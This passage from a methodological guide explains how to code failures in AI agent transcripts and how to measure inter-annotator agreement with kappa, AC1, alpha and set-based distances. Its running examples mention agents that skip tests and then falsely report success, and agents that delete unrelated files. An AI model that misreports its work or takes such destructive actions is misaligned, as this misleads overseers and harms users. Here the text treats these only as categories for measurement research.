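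The number of errors found also depends heavily on the annotators and their instructions. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professional translators mark errors under a newer protocol. They caught 90% of the errors in WMT's own ESA annotations, but those annotations included only 21% of the errors the translators marked. A count of errors per segment therefore means little without a description of the annotators.

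### One label, several labels, or several with a primary one

In the simplest design, each unit gets exactly one label. The percentages add up to 100, and Cohen's kappa applies directly. But a coder would have to label the invented transcript either "skipped check" or "false report of success", and the other failure would disappear from the data. If agents usually misreport their work after skipping a test, and coders always choose the skipped test, the published rate of false reports could be close to zero even though the failure is common. Exclusive labels also make the rates depend on each other. If a developer taught the agent to run every test, some transcripts previously labeled "skipped check" would be labeled with another failure they contain, and that failure would seem to have become more frequent. The order in which coders test the categories might also matter, and researchers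 have studied this experimentally.

Allowing several labels avoids these problems and shows which failures tend to occur together, such as skipped tests and false reports. However, coders may mark the obvious failure and forget to check for the rest. Percentages can also add up to more than 100, which confuses readers who expect them to total 100. And a plain list of labels doesn't show which failure a developer should fix first.

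A third design keeps all the labels and has the coder mark one as primary. Barke and colleagues used the earliest unrecovered failure. The codebook has to define "primary" because different definitions can lead coders to choose different failures. In the invented transcript, the earliest unrecovered failure is the skipped test in step 4, but the most harmful failure for the user is arguably the false report in step 5. Choosing the failure that caused a run to fail also requires coders to judge what would have happened without it, which they can't check by reading the transcript.

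A team can combine these designs at different levels. MQM annotators give each span one category, so a segment with several spans can have several categories. Fei and colleagues likewise allow one pattern per problem and many per transcript. For most failure coding, several labels plus a primary one is probably the safest choice. If coders can't agree on the primary label, the team can drop it and keep the rest, but it can't recover labels that nobody recorded.

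### Separating symptom, cause and severity

Some lists of codes mix answers to different questions. A coder choosing among "skipped test", "poor planning" and "serious error" might find that all three apply to the same event, because the first is a symptom visible in the transcript, the second is a possible cause, and the third is a rating of severity. It is better to record symptom, cause and severity on separate axes, which are columns that the coder fills in independently.

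MQM shows the benefit of recording severity separately from error category. In Freitag and colleagues' data, mistranslation was the most common category in both language pairs, but only 27% of mistranslations from English to German were major errors, compared with 72% from Chinese to English. A single list with categories like "bad mistranslation" would have made this difference harder to see.

The taxonomy in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) mixes axes. It sorts judge models' wrong verdicts on smartphone agents into seven root causes. One category, "surface UI match", describes why the judge model erred, which is that the screen looked like the right result. Another, "constraint violation", describes what the agent got wrong, such as ignoring the word "cheapest" in the user's request. The same case can fit both. In the paper's own example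 of a surface match, the agent had to find the cheapest flight to London, but it opened a convincing page of results and never identified the cheapest one. By the written definition, this is also a constraint violation.

Causes are the hardest of the three to code because transcripts seldom show them directly. Fei and colleagues use one axis for the stage of research where a failure appears and another for its root cause, but they assign each of the 45 patterns to exactly one cause, so choosing a pattern also fixes the cause. If an agent stops searching the literature too early, the failure is automatically coded as shallow thinking, even though Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have been short of time or tokens. A separate column for cause, with "unknown" as an allowed answer, would avoid this.

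### Do observable definitions improve agreement?

Wang and colleagues had two raters independently sort 30 of the wrong verdicts into the seven categories, and they agreed on 29 (κ = 0.957). The raters agreed on all ten cases where judge models had rejected a successful run and on 19 of the 20 where the models had accepted a failed one (κ = 0.924). The one disagreement was between "surface UI match" and "constraint violation". Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to defining the categories by concrete, observable behaviors.

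That explanation is plausible, but the raters' task was easier than it sounds. They knew whether each run had really succeeded. Four of the categories apply only to rejected successes and three only to accepted failures, so in practice the raters were choosing among three or four options. They also read the judge models' stated reasons, which often reveal the mistake. With only thirty cases, a 95% confidence interval for the share of agreement runs from about 83% to almost 100%. Testing the explanation would require rating the same cases with vaguer definitions, which nobody did.

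Fei and colleagues had three experts label 50 transcripts with the 45 patterns and revised the taxonomy along the way. Agreement reached κ = 0.85 in the fifth round. The team found it easier to settle labels for failures that leave a concrete trace, such as a code file that contradicts the report, than for those that require judging the agent's reasoning. They therefore treat the rates for one group of patterns, "cognitive depth and adaptability", as less certain. They publish no separate κ for that group, so the size of the difference is unknown, and 50 transcripts would give only a rough estimate of κ for most of the 45 patterns.

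Their counts weakly suggest that a pattern's wording matters more than its group. The judge model's analyses presented some failures as established and qualified others. "Uncorrected self-awareness" belongs to the less certain group, but a coder can verify it by finding the admitted flaw and the unchanged conclusion, and only 31 of its 691 mentions were qualified. "Lack of adversarial perspective", in the same group, depends on the agent's mindset, and 274 of its 580 mentions were qualified. The share of qualified mentions is a crude measure of certainty, though. Execution faults are about as concrete as failures get, yet half of their mentions were qualified, perhaps because many of the faults were real but minor.

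The translation data show the same pattern, with exceptions. Almaghout and colleagues found that human annotators agreed better on omissions, with an F1 of 0.36, than on awkward style, at 0.19. Rarity can't explain the difference, because awkward style was the more common label. But agreement on spelling errors was only 0.14, even though judging spelling involves little personal taste.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison. Professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations under the standard ESA instructions and under a revised version with clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial, and a written description for each range of scores. The average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100. The improvement is modest, and because several things changed together, we can't tell how much of it came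 from the clearer descriptions. It is still some of the better evidence that rewriting instructions can make annotators more consistent.

### Choosing the denominator

Even perfect labels can give opposite impressions, depending on what the team divides by. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks, and coders look for code X in the failed runs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 100 | 100 |
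| Tasks failed | 40 | 10 |
| Failed tasks with code X | 10 | 5 |
| X as a share of failures | 25% | 50% |
| X as a rate per task | 10% | 5% |

From model A to model B, code X doubles as a share of failures but halves as a rate per task. Its share rises because failures without X fall even faster, from 30 to 5. Someone choosing between the models needs the rate per task, while a developer deciding what to fix next in model B needs the share. A headline saying that X "doubled" in model B would mislead almost all other readers.

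With several labels per transcript, a team can also divide by the total number of labels, which gives a third figure. Fei and colleagues distinguish a "share" of all pattern instances from a "rate" per transcript. "Uncorrected self-awareness" occurred in 660 of their 800 transcripts, a rate of 82.5%, but made up only about 5% of the 12,712 instances.

Model B's 5% rate per task is also correct only if code X never occurred in a successful run. That is a risky assumption for a code like "repeats steps", which was more common in successful runs than in failed ones in the study that applied MAST to its own agents. If coders read model B's 90 successful runs and found X in ten of them, its rate would rise from 5% to 15%. A team that codes only failures should therefore label the figure "failed with X" rather than the rate of X.

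## Choosing an agreement statistic when labels overlap

When coders can give a transcript several codes, they may agree on some but not others, as Ana and Ben did with the invented transcript about the date bug. Cohen's kappa needs a single answer per transcript from each coder, so it can't score this case directly.

Menzner and Leidner describe two ways to measure agreement when labels overlap. A team can treat each code as its own yes-or-no question and calculate a separate kappa for it. Or it can treat each coder's whole set of labels as one value, choose a measure of distance between two sets, and calculate one agreement figure for the whole scheme.

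Per-code agreement figures show which definitions need work and which codes to measure again after a revision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that revising a category's definition invalidates its agreement estimate. A single overall figure is easier to quote, but high agreement on several codes can hide low agreement on another.

Some teams focus on the primary label instead. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labeled 536 runs of multi-agent systems with categories derived from MAST. They marked every category that applied and chose one as primary. Agreement on the primary category was 0.62 by Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two coders. This figure doesn't measure how well the annotators agreed on the other categories they marked. A fourth annotator made the final decisions and departed from the combined list of initial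 labels in 21% of the runs.

### Three ways to compare label sets

Suppose the codebook has fourteen codes, including A for a skipped check, B for a false report of success and C for a repeated step.

Hamming distance is the share of all codes on which two coders differ. If Ana marks {A, B} and Ben marks {A}, they differ on one of the fourteen codes, so the distance is 1/14. Their similarity is 1 minus the distance, or 13/14. Every code that both coders left unmarked counts as an agreement.

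Jaccard similarity excludes codes that neither coder marked. It is the number of codes both coders marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. If one coder marks {A, B} and the other marks {A}, the similarity is 1/2.

MASI is a stricter version of Jaccard similarity. In *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, Passonneau (2006) used it to compare analyses of what summaries contain. MASI multiplies the Jaccard similarity by a factor that depends on how the two sets of codes overlap. The factor is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and 0 if they share no codes.

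| Ana | Ben | Hamming similarity | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A} | 13/14 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| {A, B} | {B, C} | 12/14 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 |
| {A, B, C} | {A} | 12/14 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 |
| {A} | none | 13/14 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows how Ana and Ben labeled the invented transcript. Hamming and Jaccard give it the same score as the second row, but MASI gives it twice the second row's score because Ben's one label is among Ana's three.

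This leniency makes sense when a coder leaves out a label because they didn't think of it, but less sense when the codebook requires a decision on every code. Ben's blank next to "false report of success" then means "no" and contradicts Ana's "yes". Hamming distance fits better here, provided that the coders did consider every code. Menzner and Leidner compare this to aircraft engineers working through an inspection checklist, where an empty box means that somebody looked for the defect and didn't find it.

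When most transcripts contain no failure or only one, Jaccard and MASI depend heavily on whether the coders agree that anything went wrong. If neither coder marks a failure, Jaccard requires dividing zero by zero, so the similarity is usually set to 1, as in *explaining the jaccard metric* (2018). But if Ana marks one small failure and Ben marks none, the similarity is 0, the same as if they had each marked a failure unrelated to the other's.

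### Putting a distance into Krippendorff's alpha

None of these similarities is corrected for chance. Menzner and Leidner simulated coders who marked every code at random 80% of the time, and the average MASI similarity between them was 0.79. Krippendorff's alpha makes the correction for any distance a team chooses:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between the label sets that different coders gave the same transcript. Expected disagreement is the average distance between label sets picked from the whole collection, regardless of who assigned them or to which transcript. Here is a tiny example using Jaccard distance:

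| Transcript | Ana | Ben | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B} | {A} | 1/2 |
| 2 | {C} | {C} | 0 |
| 3 | none | none | 0 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, 0.167. The expected disagreement is the average distance over all 15 possible pairs of the six label sets. Two pairs are identical, one pair ({A, B} and {A}) is at distance 1/2, and the other twelve share no labels and are at distance 1. The average is 12.5/15 = 0.833, so α = 1 − 0.167/0.833 = 0.80.

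The same labels give an alpha of 0.74 with MASI distance and 0.76 with Hamming distance. The coders did the same work in all three cases, so a team that tries several distances and publishes the highest alpha is overstating its reliability. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan and Alonso, 2022) tested alpha on seven kinds of complex labels and identified two main obstacles to using it, which are choosing a distance and interpreting the resulting value.

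A custom distance is sometimes worth defining. Menzner and Leidner note that Hamming distance compares codes one at a time, so it ignores relations between them. If a taxonomy groups its codes into broad categories, a team might want to count confusion between two codes in the same category as a smaller disagreement than confusion across categories. Alpha allows this, but the team then has to justify the size of each distance.

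The published value also depends on which items enter the calculation. *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (Michelli, Tong and Shutova, 2024) reports an alpha of 0.77, calculated with MASI distance, for a scheme that allows up to three intentions per metaphor. Two annotators read 360 metaphors, but the calculation covers only the 301 to which both gave at least one intention. For failure codes, the same exclusion would remove every transcript in which only one coder saw a failure, and those may be the most important disagreements. In the full dataset, 827 of 988 metaphors had only one intention, so MASI's treatment of partly overlapping sets probably had little effect on the alpha.

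*THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.692 for emotions in recorded speech, after the recordings were filtered to keep majority agreement above 0.71. That figure fairly describes the recordings that were kept, but a team testing its codebook should calculate alpha before removing any contested transcripts.

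### Why kappa is low for a rare failure

Treating each code as a yes-or-no question avoids the choice of distance, but rare codes cause trouble of their own. Suppose that one code is "deletes unrelated files", and that Ana and Ben check 100 transcripts for it:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ana: no | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 94 transcripts, so raw agreement is 0.94, higher than the 0.80 they reached on "repeats steps" in the earlier example. At these rates chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, as in Artstein and Poesio's example, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.37, lower than the 0.60 for "repeats steps". Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, or the prevalence paradox.

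Positive agreement helps to explain it. This is the share of all "yes" marks that the other coder matched:

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (Ana's yes + Ben's yes) = 4/10 = 0.40

Ana and Ben made ten "yes" marks between them, and six of the ten had no match, so their positive agreement was 0.40. Two coders who each marked 5% of transcripts at random would have a positive agreement of about 0.05. When both coders mark a code equally often, kappa is positive agreement corrected for this chance level, which gives (0.40 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.37. Kappa is low even though raw agreement is high because Ana and Ben mostly marked different transcripts, while raw agreement also counts the 92 transcripts that neither of them marked.

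Many researchers nevertheless regard the low value as a defect of kappa and use a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. The most popular alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in the early 2000s. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that Gwet assumed coders are certain about some items and guess on the rest, as if by tossing a fair coin. If at least one of two coders is guessing, they agree half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of items on which at least one coder guesses.

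Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the coders use "yes" and "no". His estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average rate of "yes". It equals 1 when half the answers are "yes" and approaches 0 as a code becomes rare. For "deletes unrelated files", the estimate is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. Chance agreement is half of that, 0.095, so AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

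PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 0.5 for every code, as if both coders said "yes" half the time. Observed agreement here is 0.94, so PABAK is (0.94 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.88. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), which reports PABAK beside kappa and AC1, notes that it depends only on observed agreement. PABAK is raw agreement rescaled, so it adds no information if the table already includes the raw figure.

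| Statistic | Assumed chance agreement | Value for "deletes unrelated files" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | 0.94 |
| AC1 | 0.095 | 0.93 |
| PABAK | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Positive agreement | none | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | 0.37 |

### Should AC1 replace kappa?

Recent AI papers differ on whether to rely on kappa. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, calls its kappa values "heavily deflated" and relies on AC1 and raw agreement instead. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 cases of commercial recommendation. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but more than 96% of each company's failures were at the first stage, so 93.0% agreement was expected by chance. The paper treats the resulting kappa of 0.29 as less misleading than the raw agreement.

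One argument for AC1 is that it is often more stable than kappa. If Ben had marked one more of the transcripts that Ana marked, kappa for "deletes unrelated files" would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52, while AC1 would have risen from 0.93 to 0.94. A statistic that can change by 0.15 because of one transcript is a poor basis for rejecting a code. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less than kappa from sample to sample.

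Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested agreement statistics experimentally in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. They had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars online, so they knew the right answers. They combined the judgments into 384 sessions, each with 100 pairs of answers. They estimated chance agreement as twice the share of pairs in which both people gave the same wrong answer, and subtracted it from raw agreement to get true reliability. True reliability averaged 0.56, compared with 0.60 for AC1 and 0.24 for kappa. In the sessions with the most lopsided distribution, 99 to 1, true reliability was still 0.56 and AC1 was 0.62, but kappa was 0.04. Raw agreement best predicted which sessions were more reliable, but it overestimated reliability by 13 percentage points on average.

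This is a serious result, but the task suited AC1. Zhao and colleagues set the lengths so that people would guess only between the longest bar and the second longest. Doubling the shared wrong answers assumes that such guesses are right half the time, which is close to Gwet's coin toss. A coder who can't decide whether an agent deleted unrelated files will probably leave the box empty rather than toss a coin, since that box is almost always empty. Zhao and colleagues call for more experiments to test their findings.

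Vach and Gerke's more basic objection to AC1 is that the quantity it subtracts, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that two coders who independently apply a code at the same rate *p* will *disagree*. As the code becomes rarer, this probability falls, so AC1 rises for any given level of raw agreement. Kappa instead falls, as it should, because high raw agreement is easier to reach by chance when a code is rare. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term can't exceed 0.5 even if some coders label at random.

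They illustrate the problem with two coders who agree as little as possible given how often each marks the failure. The same problem arises when the failure is rare. Suppose two coders each mark ten transcripts out of 100, and no transcript gets a mark from both. They agree only on the 80 transcripts that neither marked, yet AC1 is 0.76. Kappa is −0.11, and positive agreement is 0.

Random labeling gives a similar result. If Ana and Ben had marked "deletes unrelated files" in a random 5% of transcripts without reading them, their expected AC1 would be about 0.90. Their actual AC1 was only slightly higher, at 0.93. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, coders who marked each code at random 20% of the time averaged 0.53 on AC1 and 0.36 on PABAK, while a kappa-type coefficient stayed near 0.

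In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, kappa was exactly 0.000 in some subsets because one annotator gave every item the same label. Kappa must then be 0, whatever the other annotator does. The annotator may have read every item carefully and labeled each one correctly, but we can't tell from the labels, because an annotator who read nothing could have produced the same ones. A kappa of 0 therefore looks less like an error, even though AC1 would have been about 0.95 if the other annotator had disagreed on 5% of the items.

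Describing AC1 values in the words used for kappa makes the problem worse. Researchers often describe kappa values with words such as "substantial" or "almost perfect", using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a widely cited study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, applied those words to AC1, and many others have done the same. Vach and Gerke object that the scale was meant for kappa, and that AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often much higher.

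*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events in videos, shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. It reports "substantial to near-perfect agreement" in its quality checks, based on AC1 values from 0.78 to 0.95. For its surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If each check was a choice between accepting and rejecting, those two numbers imply a kappa of only about 0.2.

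Kappa is unstable, but it is still a better choice than AC1 for failure codes. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role, with its own scale, but it is hard to see what that role would be here. Raw agreement already shows how often a second coder would give a transcript the same label. AC1 can be high even when coders mark different runs, so it is a poor guide for someone who needs to find, for example, the runs in which an agent deleted files.

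### Combining the codes into one figure

A team that has a kappa for each code but also wants one number for the whole scheme can use Krippendorff's alpha with Hamming distance. Menzner and Leidner worked out exactly how this alpha relates to the separate codes.

For a single code, let *d* be the share of transcripts on which the coders differ, and let *e* be the share on which they would differ by chance. If *p* is the code's prevalence, averaged over the coders, then *e* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the code's own coefficient is 1 − *d*/*e*. Alpha with Hamming distance adds up the *d* values for all codes, adds up the *e* values, and divides one total by the other. With two codes whose coefficients are κ₁ and κ₂, this gives:

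1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/(*e*₁ + *e*₂) = (*e*₁κ₁ + *e*₂κ₂)/(*e*₁ + *e*₂)

The right-hand side is an average of the separate coefficients, with each code weighted by 2*p*(1 − *p*). These coefficients use the coders' combined rate of "yes", whereas Cohen's kappa uses each coder's own rate. Both methods give the same values here because Ana and Ben mark each code equally often.

"Repeats steps" has a prevalence of 50% and a kappa of 0.60, so its weight is 0.50. "Deletes unrelated files" has a prevalence of 5% and a kappa of 0.37, so its weight is 0.095. The combined figure is:

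(0.50 × 0.60 + 0.095 × 0.37)/(0.50 + 0.095) = 0.56

Alpha also includes a correction for sample size, which here raises the result only from 0.563 to 0.565. A plain average of the two kappas would be 0.48. The combined figure is much closer to the common code's kappa of 0.60 because that code has over five times the weight of the rare one.

Rare codes therefore have little effect on the combined figure. If Ana and Ben had agreed on "deletes unrelated files" no better than chance, the figure would have been 0.50, and with perfect agreement it would have been 0.66. For a code with a prevalence of 1%, going from chance to perfect agreement would raise the figure only from 0.58 to 0.62.

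Real failure codes differ at least this much. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which gathers many agent benchmarks into one framework, used a judge model to label failures on hard tasks. For GPT-5.4 running in the Codex coding tool, "wrong factual answer" applied to 27.3% of runs and "syntax or language error" to 0.6%. At those rates, the wrong-answer code would have about 33 times the weight of the syntax-error code. The paper sensibly checked each code separately against reference labels and grouped codes with a kappa below 0.5 into an "others" category when reporting results.

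The combined alpha can therefore be high even when coders agree very poorly on a rare and dangerous failure. That may be acceptable if the team only wants to know how consistently the coders decided overall, but the combined alpha is a bad guide to whether to trust the published rate of deleted files.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a statistic closely related to this average, the "pooled kappa" recommended by NVivo, a program for coding texts. Pooled kappa averages observed and expected agreement over the codes before applying the kappa formula. For Ana and Ben's two codes, it also gives 0.56. The paper cites a simulation in which pooled kappa usually came closer to the true value than a plain average of kappas did, especially when expected agreement was 0.6 or more. This is plausible, because a plain average gives the unstable kappa of a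 rare code as much influence as any other. But pooled kappa is still a single overall value, so it doesn't show how well raters agree on each code.

### Why pooling every yes and no inflates kappa

There is another way of pooling that can look almost the same in a methods section and gives a different answer. The team puts every yes-or-no decision on every code into one table and calculates a single kappa from it. With two codes and 100 transcripts, each coder makes 200 decisions:

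| | Both yes | Only Ana | Only Ben | Neither | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats steps | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Deletes unrelated files | 2 | 3 | 3 | 92 | 0.37 |
| Both codes in one table | 42 | 13 | 13 | 132 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus twelve codes that nobody uses | 42 | 13 | 13 | 1,332 | 0.75 |

The pooled kappa of 0.67 is higher than the kappa of either code. Adding twelve codes that neither coder marks raises the pooled kappa to 0.75, although neither coder has changed any decisions about the two codes in use.

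The reason is that a pooled table has only one rate of "yes" for each coder. In the table with two codes, that rate is 55 out of 200, or 27.5%, so kappa's chance agreement is calculated as if each coder marked the common code and the rare code equally often, 27.5% of the time. But Ana and Ben both know that repeated steps are common and deleted files are rare. They could apply that knowledge without reading any transcripts, and the pooled table would count the resulting agreement as agreement beyond chance.

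Random coders show how large this effect is. Suppose two coders ignore the transcripts and mark codes at random, choosing "repeats steps" half the time and "deletes unrelated files" 5% of the time. The expected kappa for each code is 0. In the table with two codes, they would score about 0.25. With twelve unused codes added, they would score about 0.44, which a team could report as what looks like moderate agreement.

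Alpha with Hamming distance doesn't have this problem, because it estimates chance separately for each code. An unused code has a prevalence of 0 and therefore a weight of 0. AC1 and PABAK do give weight to unused codes. Menzner and Leidner demonstrate this with three annotators who looked for 31 kinds of bias in four sentences from news articles and never used 20 of them:

| Codes included | Kappa-type coefficient | AC1 | PABAK |
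|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| The 11 that someone used | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Four sentences are too few to judge the annotators, but the same arithmetic applies to any sample. A codebook with many codes that never apply will inflate AC1 and PABAK. Deleting those codes afterwards would also be unfair, because the annotators may have considered each one and correctly decided that it didn't apply. The team should settle the list of codes before coding starts and report agreement on all of them.

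### What to report

The team should choose its primary statistic before anyone codes a transcript. Menzner and Leidner warn against calculating several statistics and then picking the most favorable. For most failure taxonomies, the best choice is probably a separate kappa for each code, or a separate alpha if there are more than two coders or some labels are missing. If the team also wants one figure for the whole scheme, it can report alpha with Hamming distance, along with the weights.

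A kappa for each code isn't enough by itself. The table should also give the code's prevalence according to each coder, the raw agreement and the positive agreement. For Ana and Ben's two codes, it would look like this:

| Code | Ana's rate | Ben's rate | Raw agreement | κ | Positive agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats steps | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.88) |
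| Deletes unrelated files | 5% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.40 (0 to 0.75) |

If neither coder ever marks a code, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. The table should list it as undefined rather than 1, since nobody has shown that the coders would recognize the failure if it occurred. *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two models labeled research papers, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label, and marks kappa as undefined where a label never varies.

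The intervals come from resampling, or bootstrapping. A computer draws 100 transcripts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates every statistic. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Whose Safety?* used 2,000 resamples, drawn separately within each stratum of its sample so that every resample kept the original mix of papers.

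Each draw should take a whole transcript with all the labels both coders gave it. The fourteen decisions about one transcript aren't independent, because a confusing transcript can cause several disagreements at once. Drawing individual yes-or-no decisions would treat 100 transcripts as 1,400 independent pieces of evidence, and the intervals for any combined figure would usually be too narrow.

The interval for "deletes unrelated files" is very wide because at least one coder marked this failure in only eight transcripts, and both marked it in only two. About 13% of resamples include neither of those two, so their positive agreement is 0. We therefore can't tell from Ana and Ben's 100 transcripts whether coders can reliably recognize this failure, even though raw agreement on it was 94%.

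## Running the reliability test

The same kappa can be strong or weak evidence for a codebook, depending on how the team collected the labels. The test should show whether people who have only the codebook would produce the same data. It has six steps:

1. Train the coders on practice transcripts that won't appear in the test.
2. Freeze the codebook.
3. Draw a fresh sample of transcripts that nobody used for writing the codes or for practice.
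4. Have two or more coders label the whole sample separately. They shouldn't see each other's labels, labels proposed by a model, or the name of the system that produced the transcript.
5. Calculate agreement on each code before the coders discuss anything.
6. Go through the disagreements, revise the codebook, and test the revision on new transcripts.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) shows why coders shouldn't see proposed labels. It studies agents that blame a safety rule when the real problem is something else, such as a failed tool. In a first check, an annotator saw the judge model's label next to each of 30 responses and agreed with all of them (κ = 1.00). That agreement is very weak evidence of reliability because the visible labels could have influenced the annotator. In a second check, the annotator labeled 32 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed on 29 (κ = 0.85).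 Hiding the labels may not explain the whole drop, because the second batch included a kind of response that was missing from the first.

Recoding the same transcripts in step 6 saves time and is a reasonable way to get better labels, but it can't show how well the guideline would work on new transcripts, because the annotators have already thought about these ones. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators practiced on one separate customer-service run, froze their guideline, and independently answered three questions about each of 120 runs. They agreed only 65% of the time on one question, so both answered it again for all 120 runs. Agreement rose to 74.2%, with a kappa of 0.31.

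Repeating the test until agreement looks good introduces another bias. Some rounds go better than others by chance, and a team that stops after a good round will overstate its reliability. Fei and colleagues kept revising until their experts reached consensus, so the kappa of 0.85 from their fifth round may be too high. A team can avoid this bias by finalizing the codebook, running one more round on new transcripts, and publishing the result whatever it is.

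### What MAST's kappa of 0.88 rests on

MAST, the 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, is a useful case because its team tested several drafts and released the human labels. The paper's abstract reports a kappa of 0.88, which is based on three coders and ten transcripts. Because the abstract also mentions six expert annotators and more than 200 tasks, a reader might wrongly assume that the annotators agreed this well on a couple of hundred transcripts.

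The team derived its codes from about 150 transcripts. Three coders then separately labeled five transcripts and reached a kappa of only 0.24. They did two more rounds, each time revising the codes and then labeling five more transcripts. Kappa was 0.92 and 0.84 in these rounds, an average of 0.88. In a later round on systems the team hadn't used to build the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79.

| Round | Transcripts | Codes in the draft | κ |
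|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Second | 5 | 17 | 0.92 |
| Third | 5 | 17 | 0.84 |
| Later, on unseen systems | 4 | 14 | 0.79 |

The released labels cover 19 transcripts in four rounds, which leaves four for the last round. Each round used a different revision of the taxonomy. If the file lists the rounds in order, the 0.92 and 0.84 belong to two drafts with 17 codes each, and the 0.79 would be the only figure for the 14 codes now in use. It is probably the best estimate of the published codebook's reliability, though it comes from only four transcripts.

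The rise from 0.24 is good evidence that the revisions helped, because the coders labeled new transcripts each time and couldn't rely on remembering what they had agreed about the old ones. The first round also shows that people can read many transcripts, settle on a list of codes and still apply it very differently.

The values 0.92 and 0.84 are harder to interpret, because Cohen's kappa compares two coders on one question, and a single figure for three coders and 17 codes requires averaging or pooling. With only five transcripts, a separate kappa for each code would often be undefined or depend on one or two marks. So the team probably pooled the yes-or-no decisions on all the codes, which tends to inflate kappa, as it did for Ana and Ben. The released file contains each coder's answer for every code, so anyone can redo the calculation.

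The figures are also very sensitive to single marks. Each coder made 5 × 17 = 85 decisions in the second round. Suppose two coders each marked 20 of the 85. Kappa would be 0.93 if 19 of their marks matched, 0.87 if 18 matched and 0.80 if 17 matched. The gap between 0.92 and 0.84 could therefore come from one or two marks.

MAST's rounds can't show whether outsiders would agree as well, because the coders had revised the codes together and may have shared an understanding that the codebook doesn't spell out. The study behind *Repair or Resample?* gives some idea. Its three annotators applied four categories adapted from MAST to 536 failed runs, after training on reference examples and practice runs:

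| Category | Fleiss' κ (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Violates a constraint of the task | 0.70 (0.62 to 0.77) |
| Repeats itself or stalls | 0.37 (0.31 to 0.44) |
| Leaves a runtime problem unresolved | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.76) |
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.75) |

All four values are below 0.79. The researchers merged and extended some of MAST's codes, so this wasn't a replication, and they calculated separate kappas, which avoids the inflation that pooling causes. But their sample was more than fifty times as large as the ten transcripts used to calculate the 0.88.

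The category with the lowest agreement is the one Ana and Ben disagreed about. *Repair or Resample?* gives a rule that would have settled their argument. Repetition counts only after the transcript has shown that the current plan can't succeed, and one justified retry isn't enough. The paper cites the low agreement as a reason for this rule but leaves further independent coding to future work, so we don't know how much the rule improves agreement.

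### How many transcripts a rare code needs

Ten transcripts can't test a rare code, because the failure may never appear in them. By the earlier formula for missed categories, ten random transcripts have only a 40% chance of including a failure with a prevalence of 5%, and about a 10% chance at a prevalence of 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case of a failure with prevalence *p*, a team needs

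*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

transcripts, rounded up. The last column of this table gives the approximate number needed for a 95% chance of seeing ten cases:

| Prevalence | To see one case | To see ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 75 |
| 5% | 59 | 310 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,570 |

The middle column is a bare minimum, because a single case gives the coders one chance to agree. Even ten cases give only a rough estimate. If a coder recognizes eight out of ten, the 95% interval for the share the coder would recognize in general runs from 44% to 97%.

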